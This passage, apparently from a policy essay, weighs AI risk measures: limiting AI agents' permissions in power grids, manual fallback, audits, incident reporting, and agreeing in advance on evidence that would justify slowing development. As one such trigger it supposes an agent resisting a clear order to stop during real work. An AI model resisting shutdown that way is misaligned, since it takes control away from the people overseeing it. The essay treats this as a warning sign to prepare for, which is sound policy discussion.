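In the forecasts of smaller harms, experts and superforecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, which suggests starting there. A power company can protect itself against both by limiting what its AI agents may do, keeping a way to run the grid by hand, and practising doing so. These measures make sense whether a future attacker is a criminal, a malfunctioning model or a machine with a will of its own. So do independent audits and a duty to report serious incidents,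 which would also give forecasters better data.

A sceptic could even support preparing for a pause without supporting a pause. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement asked for the means to slow down together, such as ways to check that other countries are keeping an agreement. Those means would cost far less than a pause, and nobody would have to use them if the danger never appeared. Governments and companies could also agree in advance what evidence would make them slow down, for example an agent that resists a clear order to stop during real work. Such an agreement would be harder to negotiate after an incident, when every company would have a reason to explain away its own system's behaviour.

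An immediate halt is different because its drawbacks begin at once. Someone who puts the risk at 20% may think almost any delay is worthwhile if it makes AI safer, but someone who puts it at 0.12% will want to know how much safer, and what sick people would lose in the meantime.
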